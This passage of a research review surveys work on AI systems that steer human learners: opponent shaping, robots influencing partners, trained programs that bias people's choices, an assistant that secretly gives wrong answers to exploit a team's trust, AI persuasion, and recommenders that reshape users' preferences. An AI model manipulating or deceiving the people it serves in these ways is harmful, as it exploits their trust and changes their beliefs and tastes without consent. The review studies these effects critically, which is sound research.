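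Finding the best schedule against a mean-based learner is harder. Her running totals are a point in a space with one dimension per action, and the shaper has to steer that point through regions where her choices benefit the shaper. Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the best route. The titles of *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) suggest that such problems are often hard. That limits perfect exploitation, but a shaper can still profit from a good schedule, as the game above shows.

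### When the shaper doesn't know the learner's payoffs

Those results assume that the shaper knows what the learner wants. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) studies a shaper that has to find out by playing. It proves that no algorithm can guarantee the leader's optimum if the shaper knows only that the learner uses a no-regret learning rule. The proof uses two games that look identical to the shaper. In this version, each cell gives the payoffs when the learner goes left and when she goes right.

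| Shaper's move | Shaper's payoff | Learner's payoff, game 1 | Learner's payoff, game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0 | 0, 0.1 | 1, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0.1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

In game 1 the learner always prefers right, so the shaper's best option is to play down and earn 0.1. In game 2 she prefers left when the shaper plays up and right when the shaper plays down. The shaper could get her to play left by playing up slightly more than half the time, and would then earn almost 0.5.

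But suppose that she goes right every time in game 2, as she would in game 1. The shaper can't tell the games apart. If its algorithm does well in game 1, it settles on down in both, and in game 2 it earns 0.1 where it could have had nearly 0.5. She has no regret, because right is her best response to down. She earns 1 a round, about twice what she would have earned if the shaper had steered her successfully. (To remain a no-regret learner against any shaper, she switches to a standard algorithm if the shaper strays from down too often.)

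This shows that a learner can protect herself by hiding what she wants, but not that people do so. The proof designs her strategy for the shaper's particular algorithm, and a real user doesn't know the algorithm of the system she faces. Her protection also depends entirely on the shaper not knowing her payoffs. If it knew them, it could steer her in either game.

Approximate payoffs are enough, and some of their features don't matter. Multiplying all her payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change her best responses. Neither does adding an amount that depends only on the shaper's move, such as the negative payoff from the annoying notifications in the earlier bonus example.

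Zhang and colleagues recover payoffs in two cases where the shaper knows more about how she learns. In the first, she has two actions, and each of her updates moves towards the better response to the shaper's last move. Suppose a company pays a bonus on some share of days, and a user finds visiting worthwhile only if that share is above 30%. The company doesn't know this threshold. It tries 50%, and she starts visiting more. It tries 25%, and she visits less. It then tries 37.5%, and continues to halve the range in which the threshold could lie. After ten trials, it knows her threshold to within a tenth of a percentage point.

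In the second case, the learner uses mirror ascent, a family of gradient-like methods that includes multiplicative weights, and the shaper knows her step sizes. With multiplicative weights, the change in the log-odds between two of her actions equals the step size times the difference in their payoffs. If the odds rise from 1 to 1.22 with a step size of 0.2, the payoff difference is $\ln(1.22)/0.2$, or about 1. The shaper plays each of its own actions many times to average out the noise, and fills in the payoffs row by row.

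In both cases the shaper then commits to a fixed mix. At the leader's optimum the learner is usually indifferent between two responses, so a small error could lead her to choose the wrong one. The shaper therefore keeps a safety margin. In the bonus example, it pays on 31% of days instead of 30%. If exploration takes up only a small share of the rounds, the shaper's average payoff still approaches the leader's optimum.

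Both methods would be harder to use on people. The shaper in this theory sees the learner's probabilities, whereas a company sees only whether a user visited. For the methods to work, the user would also have to learn in the same way from every outcome. If she learned twice as fast from losses as from gains, the second method would make her losses look twice as large as they are.

Later work gives the shaper other ways to learn what people want. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026), a mediator who doesn't know the players' payoffs first learns about them, then steers the players with recommendations and payments. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), robots choose actions that lead people into situations where their behaviour reveals their goals.

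### Robots whose human partners change

Robotics researchers have tried several of these ideas with people. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) models the learner by summarising its recent strategy in a few numbers. One neural network uses the last interaction to predict the learner's strategy in the next. A second network checks the prediction by using it to reconstruct what then happens to the robot. The robot trains to maximise its reward over many interactions, so it can benefit from changing the learner's next strategy.

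In a test on air hockey between two robot arms, the method, called LILI, controlled the blocker. The striker always changed its aim to avoid the place where the blocker had last made a save. LILI blocked 91% of the final 100 shots, compared with 44% for a standard algorithm with no model of the striker. When blocks on the left earned a bonus, LILI got the striker to aim left 41% of the time. A version that predicted the striker's strategy without trying to influence it faced shots spread evenly across the three possible directions.

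Only that second version played a human. It blocked 29 of 40 shots from one expert, compared with 18 for the standard algorithm. Xie and colleagues had planned to test full LILI on people but found it "too brittle". It had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed when people's shots were less precise than the robot's. The experiment therefore shows influence over a robot and prediction of one person, but not influence over a person.

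Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on human play from the start, using only recordings of pairs of people and no simulator. The game was a simplified *Overcooked*, in which two players share a kitchen and deliver soups. Ten people then played with the agent. In one task, soups earned double if the human delivered them, and the agent learned to leave a plate near its partner, who dropped an onion, took the plate and served the soup. Nobody in the recordings had passed a plate this way. The agent had combined examples of people putting plates down with examples of people picking up nearby plates.

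In a second experiment, the agent also estimated its partner's current strategy. Tomato soups earned double, but the partner didn't know this. The agent learned to block the way to the onions until the partner seemed to be going for tomatoes, and then go back to work. When paired with people, it earned more than agents that didn't estimate the partner's strategy. With a scripted partner that always took onions, all the agents did about equally well, so this agent's advantage came from how people responded.

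Hong and colleagues also report higher rewards in the last 100 time steps than in the first 100 and take this as evidence of influence. This is weaker evidence than that from the scripted partner, because players have to collect ingredients and wait for soup to cook before they can earn anything.

*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) models how people's beliefs about a robot's movement change with what they see. Because people may follow gradients, overlook evidence or misjudge things in consistent ways, Tian and colleagues trained a transformer to predict these changes instead of choosing a learning rule in advance. They couldn't observe beliefs directly, so they looked for the learning rule that made people's observed actions most probable, assuming that people act nearly optimally given their beliefs.

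The first tests of the method used simulated learners whose beliefs could be checked. Some learners updated their beliefs by following gradients, and others did so only when an observation was surprising enough. The robot brought both kinds to correct beliefs faster than practice alone. It then usually stopped intervening, but it had to continue with one of the learners that ignored small surprises.

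In the test on people, they fitted a model to 12 participants who were learning to use hand gestures to steer a robot arm that drifted to one side. Ten new participants then used the arm both with and without the robot altering their commands to teach them about the drift. The robot exaggerated the drift at first, and participants' commands were significantly closer to optimal with teaching than without. The evidence that teaching made them improve faster is weaker. Faster improvement should make the benefit of teaching differ between the first and second halves of the sessions, but the test for that difference fell short of significance ($p = 0.098$).

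In another set of simulations, the robot could influence what the learner wanted. A person wanted to put an object in a tray, and only the robot knew the tray was too full. The robot was rewarded for finishing the task with little intervention, not for changing the person's goal. But because its model included the person's learning, it pushed hard early until the person's goal changed, and then had little left to do. A robot that assumed fixed goals struggled for a while and then gave in. Tian and colleagues note that only a subgoal might have changed while the person's deeper preferences stayed the same, and a robot often couldn't tell the difference.

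More recent work studies longer-term interaction between people and robots. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) found, in online and in-person studies, that robots relying on a fixed model of people influenced them correctly for a handful of interactions, then failed as people adapted. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) addresses this by modelling a driver as having a strategy that changes quickly and beliefs about the robot that change slowly. Its robot car weighs influence against the driver's trust when changing lanes. A model fitted only to first encounters may miss the slow changes in belief.

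### Driving a model beyond its data

A learner model is most reliable in situations like those in its data, but a shaper's search can lead away from those situations. The shaper looks for the actions with the highest predicted return, and some predictions are high only because the model is wrong. A wider search is more likely to find such errors.

The earlier bonus example shows how this happens. The AI's return is $y - x^2/2$, where $x$ is the bonus and $y$ is the number of visits per day. Suppose the company has tried bonuses between 0 and 0.5 and found that $y = x$. A model that extends this pattern predicts the highest return, 0.5, at a bonus of 1. But if the user has no time for more than 0.5 visits a day, a bonus of 1 gives a return of $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$. The company would have earned 0.375 by staying at 0.5, the best bonus in its data. More data from the same range wouldn't reveal the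 mistake.

Hong and colleagues guarded against this with conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty to the training of the agent's action values:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the second average covers only actions in the recordings. Suppose there are two actions, each with an estimated value of 1, and only the first appears in the recordings. The bracket is then about 0.7. If the estimate for the second action rises to 5, the bracket rises to about 4. Training therefore pushes that estimate down unless something in the recordings supports it.

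The penalty didn't stop the agent from discovering the plate trick, because each part of the trick appeared in the recordings. The penalty would help less if the whole sequence affected people in a way that its parts did not. For example, someone who picks up a plate once may object when her partner has put plates in her way 20 times.

This problem is harder for a shaper because the person's internal state can move outside the range covered by the data even when every action stays within it. For example, records of people who used an app for a week include no one who has spent a year with a system trained to steer them. A recurrent network will still produce a prediction for that year, and its output may not show that the data don't support it.

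One precaution is to limit the shaper to responses that suit partners it has seen. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) sorts partners' strategies into groups, keeps checking which group best predicts the present partner, and allows for switches between them. The method avoids feeding an unfamiliar person's behaviour directly into a network trained on others, an approach that can be brittle. With a new kind of partner, it does no worse than the best response to the closest strategy it knows, but that response could be very poor if no known strategy is close.

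A designer can also try the shaper on a few people, record how they react and refit the model. This adds data on situations that the shaper causes and the original data lacked. But the shaper can exploit the refitted model in new ways, so the designer would have to repeat the process. Even within the range of the data, steering fitted to one learner can fail on another, so success against a simulated person can't replace a test on real people.

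## Testing trained steering on people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained programs to steer simulated people and then tested the programs on 660 real people. They called each program an adversary, though one was trained to produce a fair outcome. The experiments come close to a human test of opponent shaping because each program had learned how its present choices would affect what people did later, although none used LOLA or its relatives.

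### From recorded choices to live steering

The researchers began by recording people who did a task without any steering, and fitted a recurrent network to the records. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, had proposed networks of this kind because standard learning models can miss some of what people do. On trial $t$, the network combines its previous internal state $x_{t-1}$ with the person's last action $a_{t-1}$, the reward for that action $r_{t-1}$, and whatever is now on the screen, $o_t$:

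$$x_t = f_\Theta(x_{t-1},\ a_{t-1},\ r_{t-1},\ o_t).$$

It converts $x_t$ into a probability for each possible next action. Once the weights $\Theta$ fit the records, the researchers freeze them.

Next, a reinforcement-learning agent trains on the frozen network. It chooses which rewards or pictures the simulated person gets, and earns a reward when that person does what the designer wants. In the choice task described below, training took up to 900,000 iterations, far too many to run on people.

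Finally, new people do the task. The network no longer makes choices itself, but updates its internal state after each choice the person makes. In two of the three tasks, the agent uses that state as a summary of what the person has learned so far.

LOLA differentiates through the learner's update, whereas Dezfouli's agents learn by trial and error on the network, which makes them more like M-FOS and SHAPER. A LOLA shaper also changes the learner's parameters. With Dezfouli's agents, the learner's weights stay fixed and only $x_t$ changes, and it resets for each new person. For a real participant, $x_t$ stands for what she has learned in the last few minutes, such as which option seems to give rewards.

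### A choice between two squares

In the first task, people chose between a left and a right square 100 times, and saw a smiling face if their choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the agent decided which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, and it aimed to get people to choose one square, the target, as often as possible.

The agent could do this because people saw only the result for the square they chose. Suppose it can find 25 trials on which a person is 90% likely to choose the target. If it puts all of the other square's rewards on those trials, the person will find only two or three of the rewards.

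Dezfouli and colleagues fitted their network to the choices of 484 people, using data that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) had made available in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. The trained agent then got 157 new people to choose the target 70% of the time. It had reached 76.4% with simulated people, so the shift from an even split was about three-quarters as large in real people. The team suggests that the two groups of participants may have differed. Extrapolation error could also have contributed, though the team had limited the network to ten units to reduce it.

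In simulations, the agent often began with a run of rewards on the target. Once the simulated person had settled there, it used up the other square's rewards when the person would not see them. After that, it rewarded the target only occasionally and saved the remaining rewards for drawing the person back if they strayed. If the simulated person tended to try the other square once and then return to the target, the agent put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

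A second agent, trained to steer Q-learners, got them to choose the target 73.4% of the time with different tactics. In the first half, it gave the target few rewards and the other square none. It then used up most of the other square's rewards near the end.

| Agent trained to steer | Tested on | Share of choices for the target |
|---|---|---|
| People | Simulated people | 76.4% |
| People | Real people | 70% |
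| People | Simulated Q-learners | 55.2% |
| Q-learners | Q-learners | 73.4% |
| Q-learners | Simulated people | 58.1% |

Each agent lost most of its effect on the other kind of learner. Both cross-tests were simulations, according to the supplement by Dezfouli and colleagues, so nobody has tried the Q-learning agent on real people. Q-learning is a popular model of how people learn in tasks like this one, but a designer who relied on it would probably have steered people only slightly.

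### Slips and trust

The second task tested self-control. People had to press the space bar when they saw one shape and hold back when they saw another. They had to press on 90% of the 350 trials, so pressing became routine. The agent controlled the order of the shapes but not how often each appeared, and it chose the order without seeing how anyone responded.

With the agent's order, 139 people made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 in random order. In the earlier data, people were more likely to make errors late in the task, so the agent put more of the "hold back" trials towards the end. It still spread them out, perhaps because people would have been on their guard if many came close together. The analysis excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors, which may have hidden part of the effect by removing the people the agent affected most.

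Of the three, this is the weakest evidence about learning. To cause extra errors, the agent needed to predict when people make mistakes, which may depend more on tiredness or habit than on anything they learn from the sequence.

The third task is closest to the games in the opponent-shaping literature, because two players have partly opposed interests and meet repeatedly. In each of ten rounds, a person gets 20 units of money and invests some of them with a partner. The experimenter triples the investment, and the partner sends back as much of it as it likes. If the person invests $x$ and the partner returns a share $\rho$ of the tripled amount, they earn

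$$20 - x + 3x\rho \quad \text{and} \quad 3x(1-\rho).$$

Dezfouli and colleagues first had 232 people play with a partner that chose $\rho$ at random from 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. People generally invested more after a generous repayment. The team fitted a network to these games and trained two agents to take the partner's role. It trained MAX to earn as much as possible over the ten rounds and FAIR to make the two players' total earnings equal.

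MAX played with 209 new people. It made high repayments in the early rounds, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little at first, it repaid up to 75% to encourage them. Similarly, M-FOS played tit-for-tat with naive learners until they cooperated, then exploited them.

FAIR, which played with 155 people, also built trust at the start, because it can't equalise earnings if people invest too little. The two players earn the same in a round when

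$$\rho = \frac{2}{3} - \frac{10}{3x}.$$

For an investment of 10 units this is one-third, and both players get 20. For an investment of 20 it is one-half, and both get 30. Below 5 units the formula gives a negative number, so the person comes out ahead even if the partner keeps everything. FAIR therefore used generous repayments to raise low investments, and later roughly followed the formula. (It steered people as deliberately as MAX did, so whether either agent manipulated them can't depend on steering alone.)

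Both agents met their goals. MAX earned significantly more than FAIR or the random partner, and the earnings gap was significantly smaller with FAIR than with the other two. Both agents did slightly worse with real people than in simulation.

The random partner is easy to beat, however. It gave back half of the tripled money on average, so an agent could have earned more than the random partner by repaying less, at least until people noticed. Measuring how much MAX gained from its model of people would require comparing it with a simple rule, such as repaying half for five rounds and then nothing.

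### A competition to bias choices

The two-squares task has such a comparison because it comes from a competition. Dan and Loewenstein wanted to know whether designers who use a mathematical model of learning, which they called choice engineering, can bias people's choices more than designers who rely on psychological rules of thumb, which they called choice architecture.

In their own simulations, engineering worked better than a rule of thumb, provided that the model of the learner was right. A fixed list of rewards optimised for Q-learners got them to choose the target 64% of the time. The rule of thumb, which put all the target's rewards at the start and all the other option's at the end, reached 55%. A list optimised for CATIE, a different model of human choice, reached 53%. A program that chose each reward in response to the learner's past choices reached 70% with the right model and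 52% with the wrong one.

Dan and Loewenstein then invited entries for a test on people. Entrants could submit a fixed list of rewards or a program that responded to each participant. As in Dezfouli's task, each option had to receive exactly 25 rewards over 100 trials. The organisers recruited 3,521 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each participant made 100 choices under a single entry. The organisers assigned more participants to entries that were doing well.

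Two doctoral students in neuroscience submitted the most successful entry, RaCaS, short for "regularity as carrot and stick". According to *Behind RaCaS*, the idea came from testing fixed lists on colleagues, who kept saying they had worked out the logic, so the students decided to give people a pattern to find. RaCaS first rewarded every second click on the target, then every third, fourth and fifth. If a participant tried the other option, the pattern stopped, and it resumed only when she had committed to the target again. The program placed rewards for the other option on trials when the target also carried a reward, or saved them for the end.

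Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) reported in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* that participants under RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time. Two slightly different versions of the program scored 70.4% and 69.2%, so the result was probably not a fluke of picking the best of many entries.

RaCaS used no fitted model of learning, yet it did as well as Dezfouli's trained agent. The two were tested in separate experiments with the same task, pay and recruitment site. The students had also submitted a hand-made fixed list that got about 64%, which did not differ significantly from the winning fixed list. The hand-made list followed the same plan for everyone, so most of the 20-point shift may be possible without watching the individual. In this task, at least, training on a simulated person seems to have added little beyond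 what good intuition could achieve.

The steering reduced people's rewards very slightly. Participants under RaCaS earned about 25 rewards, no more than they would have got by choosing at random. Those who split their choices fairly evenly averaged 28, and the rest averaged 24.6. Under the other entries, the same two groups averaged 30.6 and 28.6.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues take the results as evidence that people value regularity for its own sake. A simpler explanation may be that participants cared only about rewards and relied on what they had seen. RaCaS participants found about three rewards on the target side for every one on the other, but chose the target only a little over twice as often, so in their experience a click on the target was more likely to be rewarded.

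According to the analysis, it is unclear whether people liked the pattern's predictability, enjoyed a sense of control or responded only to the rewards. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by comparing RaCaS with a version that gave rewards equally often but at irregular intervals. Dezfouli's agent got the same result without anyone telling it to create a pattern, so a shift of this size doesn't require a designed pattern.

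### A hostile assistant and a stubborn car

In both versions of the two-squares task, the program controlled every reward. An AI assistant usually has less control and has to influence people through its advice. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) studied 25 teams of three university students who answered trivia questions with help from an AI assistant. In each of 25 rounds, team members divided points among themselves and the assistant according to how much they trusted each answer, and the team scored the points it had given to correct answers.

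For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. In the remaining 15, it worked against the students without their knowledge. A planning program decided when the assistant should be right or wrong, using a model of how the team's trust would change.

Thirteen teams faced an assistant that used a neural network fitted to data from human teams. Their scores fell significantly compared with the no-attack rounds ($p < 0.01$). The other 12 teams faced an assistant that used a psychological model, in which trust depends on counts of past successes and failures. Their scores also fell, but not significantly ($p = 0.12$). Musaffar and colleagues say that both versions can harm a team, but the evidence is good only for the neural-network version.

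The difference between the two groups was itself significant ($p < 0.05$), which fits the idea that a better model of people improves steering. But the two assistants also had different objectives and planned different distances ahead, so the quality of the model may not fully explain the difference. No group had an assistant that was wrong just as often but at random. Any unreliable assistant would lower the score of a team that trusted it, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from planning around trust.

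Students in the group with the neural network did respond, giving fewer and fewer points to the assistant's answers as the rounds went on. Musaffar and colleagues point out that this distrust came too late, after the assistant had done significant harm. The trivia task also favoured the students, because they learned the right answer after every round. A team that got its feedback months later, or never, would have much less evidence for judging the assistant.

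*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* found a similar trade-off between influence and trust in an in-person study where people repeatedly encountered a merging robot car. One version of the car prioritized trust and tended to give way. People learned this and took advantage of it, gaining more ground at each encounter. A version that prioritized influence held them back, but their median trust rating was 2, compared with 5 for the car that gave way. A third version switched between the two approaches and held people back about as well, with a median trust rating of 3, though they found it less predictable. Here the human results closely matched the simulations, including the way people learned to exploit the car, which a shaper trained on passive learners would not account for.

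### Persuasion in a conversation

Most AI systems that people deal with today influence them through conversation, and there is strong evidence that they can do it well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a topic unrelated to politics.

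Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with the control group. The AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Eight hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI, did not significantly improve the debaters. In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. After talking to professional fundraisers, they gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and after talking to an AI model, 21.3 pence more.

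These numbers aren't directly comparable to the 70% in the two-squares task, because they measure how far people moved on a rating scale after a single conversation, while the 70% is how often people chose an option when a program controlled what they learned from each choice. The AI models were also ordinary commercial ones instructed to provide information. Nobody had trained them for the experiment on a model of how these people learn, or rewarded them for what people would do in a later conversation.

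The AI models seem to have won by supplying more information, some of it wrong. They made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the experimenters restricted them to the debaters' speed and message length, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Nothing in the results requires assuming that the models anticipated how people would learn.

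Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether the effect lasted, which the steering experiments did not. They contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who re-rated their attitudes, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

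A single conversation thus changed opinions slightly. A shaper would have many conversations and could plan each one with the next in mind, but these experiments didn't test how the effects of repeated conversations add up.

### Opponent-shaping algorithms and human players

No published experiment appears to have tested LOLA, M-FOS, SHAPER or any other named opponent-shaping algorithm against people. One could exist under another name, since psychologists and roboticists use their own terms for this kind of work. Xie and colleagues planned a similar test of the full version of LILI on people, but the algorithm proved too brittle.

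Some of the algorithms are hard to reproduce even when the learners are programs. Before holding a tournament between shaping methods, Lee and colleagues checked whether each one behaved as its original paper reported. LOLA did, averaging a return of −1.04 in the prisoner's dilemma compared with the published −1.06. LOQA and Advantage Alignment failed the check, so Lee and colleagues left them out.

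It is also unclear how much an opponent-shaping algorithm would add. Once a designer has a frozen network to train against, ordinary reinforcement learning can find a policy that does well over the whole task, as it did for MAX. A more specialised method might help if people changed how they learn during a longer relationship, or if they tried to steer the machine in return.

The ten-round trust game would be a good way to test this. An experimenter could train SHAPER and MAX on the same simulated people, then randomly assign new participants to SHAPER, MAX, or a simple rule that repays well at first and then stops.

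### Duration, stakes and preferences

All the steering experiments that report what they paid were short and had little money at stake.

| Experiment | Length | What depended on people's choices | Later follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares (Dezfouli and colleagues; the competition) | 100 choices | 1 cent per reward | None reported |
| Self-control | 350 trials | Nothing; flat fee of 40 cents | None reported |
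| Trust game | 10 rounds | 1 cent per unit | None reported |
| Trivia teams | 25 rounds | The team's score | None reported |
| Persuasion about policies | Median of 14 minutes | Nothing | 5 to 10 months |
| Persuasion to donate | Median of 10 minutes | Up to £1 | About 4.5 months |

Higher stakes could push the results in either direction. Someone with a month's wages at risk would have more reason to check whether the other square had started to pay, but might be less willing to leave an option that seemed to work. People might also respond differently if they knew about the steering. The competition's participants and the trivia teams did not know that a program was trying to influence them. In Cen and colleagues' experiment, people behaved differently when told how an algorithm learned from them.

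The effects in the two-squares task are large by the standards of research on influencing choices. The standardised effect of RaCaS was 1.16, meaning participants' average preference for the target was 1.16 standard deviations above an even split. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues contrast this with a meta-analysis of nudges, which put the average effect at 0.04 after correcting for publication bias. But a nudge, such as a default option on a form, is one of many influences on a person's choice, whereas RaCaS controlled all the evidence people had about two options they had no other reason to care about.

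None of the steering experiments shows that people's preferences changed, meaning what they want rather than what they do. People in the two-squares task wanted rewards at the start and at the end, but their beliefs about where to find them changed. In the trust game, MAX changed what people expected from their partner. The experience might also have made them more reluctant to trust strangers in general, but nobody measured this.

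The persuasion results are harder to interpret. A person who gives more to Save the Children after a conversation may have come to care more about children, or she may have learned how much a donation can achieve. The AI was told to give concrete facts about the effect of donations, so a change in belief is at least a plausible explanation.

A small addition to the two-squares task would help separate a change in what participants believe from a change in what they like. After the last trial, the experimenter could tell participants that both squares will now pay at random and equally often, check that they believe it, and offer an extra cent for each choice of the square they had been steered away from. Participants should take the extra cent if only their beliefs had changed, so continuing to choose the target square would be some evidence that they had come to like it.

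## Adding preferences that change

LOLA and its successors, including SOS, COLA, POLA, M-FOS, SHAPER and Advantage Alignment, can't change a learner's preferences because they take its reward function as fixed and change only its policy.

A learner that has come to cooperate with a tit-for-tat player in the prisoner's dilemma still has the same payoffs as before. It cooperates because its partner cooperates in return. If it later played against one that always defects, its gradient steps would lead it back to defection.

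Suppose the learner came to care about its partner and added the partner's payoff, weighted by $c$, to its own. Defecting gains a player one point and takes two from the partner, so a learner with $c$ above one half does better by cooperating, even in a single round and whatever the partner does. An AI that raised $c$ from 0 to 0.6 would have changed what the learner counts as good, and the learner would keep cooperating with a defector.

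### Reward parameters and policy parameters

A model of preference change needs a second variable. Let $\theta_h$ be the person's policy parameters, as before, and let $w$ be a reward parameter, which fixes what counts as good for her. Each has its own update:

$$\theta_h \leftarrow \theta_h + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_h} V_h(\theta_a, \theta_h;\, w), \qquad w \leftarrow f(w, a).$$

The first update makes the person better at pursuing what she currently wants. The second changes her preferences $w$, and the change depends on the AI's action $a$. LOLA is the special case in which $w$ stays fixed. If $w$ changed independently of the AI's action, as tastes do with age, the AI could predict the change but not influence it.

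A naive learner's policy update always points towards a higher return for the learner, but nothing in $f$ requires the reward update to give the person a taste that is good for her. Once $w$ has changed, there is also no longer a single return for judging whether she gained or lost.

### Preference-based opponent shaping

One algorithm has a name that suggests it does all this. Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games*, use "preference" for an agent's leaning towards cooperation or competition. Their preference parameter is the weight $c$ from the example above. If $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the two agents' losses (returns with the sign reversed), the first agent trains to reduce

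$$L_1 + c_1 L_2.$$

A positive $c_1$ makes the agent cooperative, and a negative one makes it competitive. The agents update their policies by applying SOS to these modified losses, and they update the weights by gradient descent. Each agent also estimates from recent steps how far the other's weight tends to move when its own does. The method is meant to help them escape poor equilibria, such as the stag hunt outcome in which both players get 1 when they could have had 4. Qiao and colleagues report that LOLA and SOS tend to end up there.

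Formally, $c$ is a reward parameter that another agent can influence. But the agents are programs that use goodwill as a training tool, and success is still measured by their original losses. Qiao and colleagues took the idea from human reciprocity but don't model how a person's tastes respond to what an AI shows her. The method also assumes full access to the other agent's rewards and gradients.

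### An illustration with two items

This example uses made-up numbers. An AI system shows a person one item per period for five periods. Her taste $w$ starts at 0.2. Item A is worth $3w$ to her and item B is worth $1-w$. Each time she sees A, her taste moves halfway from its current value to 1, and seeing B does not change it.

If the AI always shows B, she gets 0.8 each time, or 4.0 in total. If it always shows A, her taste in the five periods is 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. Valued by her taste in each period, the items are worth 0.6, 1.8, 2.4, 2.7 and 2.85 to her, or 10.35 in total. The comparison looks different if we use one taste to value all five periods.

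| Taste that judges the items | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| Her taste in each period | 10.35 | 4.0 |
| Her initial taste (0.2) | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Her taste in the fifth period under A (0.95) | 14.25 | 0.25 |

The person she was at the start would have chosen B. The person she becomes is glad that the AI didn't.

An AI that maximises her current enjoyment and looks one period ahead compares 0.6 with 0.8 and shows B. Her taste doesn't change, so it keeps showing B. An otherwise identical AI that looks two periods ahead also counts the effect of showing A now, which changes her taste and makes A worth 1.8 in the next period. Showing A twice earns 2.4 and showing B twice earns 1.6, so it shows A. From then on she prefers A.

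This resembles the bonus example in the section on computing the shaping term, where look-ahead also changed what the AI did. But in that example the person's payoffs stayed fixed, so we could say exactly what she gained or lost.

### Dynamic-reward decision problems

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave problems of this kind a general form. They started from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential decisions, which has states, actions, a transition rule and one reward function. Their dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP, has a family of reward functions, and the transition rule also governs which of them the person holds:

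$$M = \big\langle S,\ W,\ A,\ T(s', w' \mid s, w, a),\ \{R_w(s, a, s')\}_{w \in W} \big\rangle.$$

(They write $\theta$ for the reward parameter. Here it is $w$, because $\theta$ already stands for policy parameters.)

| Part of the DR-MDP | In the shaper–learner model | In the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| States $S$ | The situation, including the learner's current policy | One state, which never changes |
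| Reward parameters $W$ | The reward functions the learner could have; LOLA allows only one | Tastes from 0.2 towards 1 |
| Actions $A$ | The shaper's actions | Show A or show B |
| Transition rule $T$ | How the world responds and how the learner updates | A moves taste halfway to 1 |
| Rewards $R_w$ | The learner's reward, for each value of $w$ | $3w$ for A, $1-w$ for B |

The shaper's own return, $V_a$, has no counterpart in the table. In a DR-MDP the designer builds the AI's objective out of the person's rewards, so the model describes a system meant purely to serve her. But her rewards at different times may conflict. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function she could come to have. The illustration is ambiguous because tastes below 0.25 favour B and tastes above 0.25 favour A. A problem with a single reward function is never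 ambiguous in this way, so the question of which preferences count can't come up in LOLA.

One can treat taste as another feature of the state, like the weather, and write a single reward function that depends on it. Carroll and colleagues argue that this function must still specify which taste is used to judge each step. The most natural choice is the person's current taste, which may look like a technical detail but is a substantive answer to that question.

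### Eight ways to score a policy

Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria. The last column of the table applies each to the illustration, assuming the person would see only B if the AI did nothing.

| Criterion | What the AI maximises | Choice in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step judged by the taste at that step | Always A |
| Final reward | Every step judged by the taste after the last step | Always A |
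| Initial reward | Every step judged by the taste at the start | Always B |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step judged by the taste she would have had without the AI | Always B |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the course of her taste as it would have been | Always B |
| Myopic reward | The next step only, judged by the current taste | Always B |
| Privileged reward | Every step judged by one taste that the designer picks | B if that taste is below 0.25, A if above |
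| ParetoUD | An efficient policy that no possible taste rates below inaction | Always B |

A recommender system that learns by reinforcement to collect as many clicks as it can over time is maximising real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user likes at that moment. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one gives a reward of −100 under his current preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each further one then gives 100. Leaving him alone gives 10 a step. Over three steps, converting him gives a total of 100, while respecting his wishes gives 30. They also prove that, in problems with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone, a real-time maximiser with a long enough horizon will bring about the change if the best long-run average reward is higher after it than without it.

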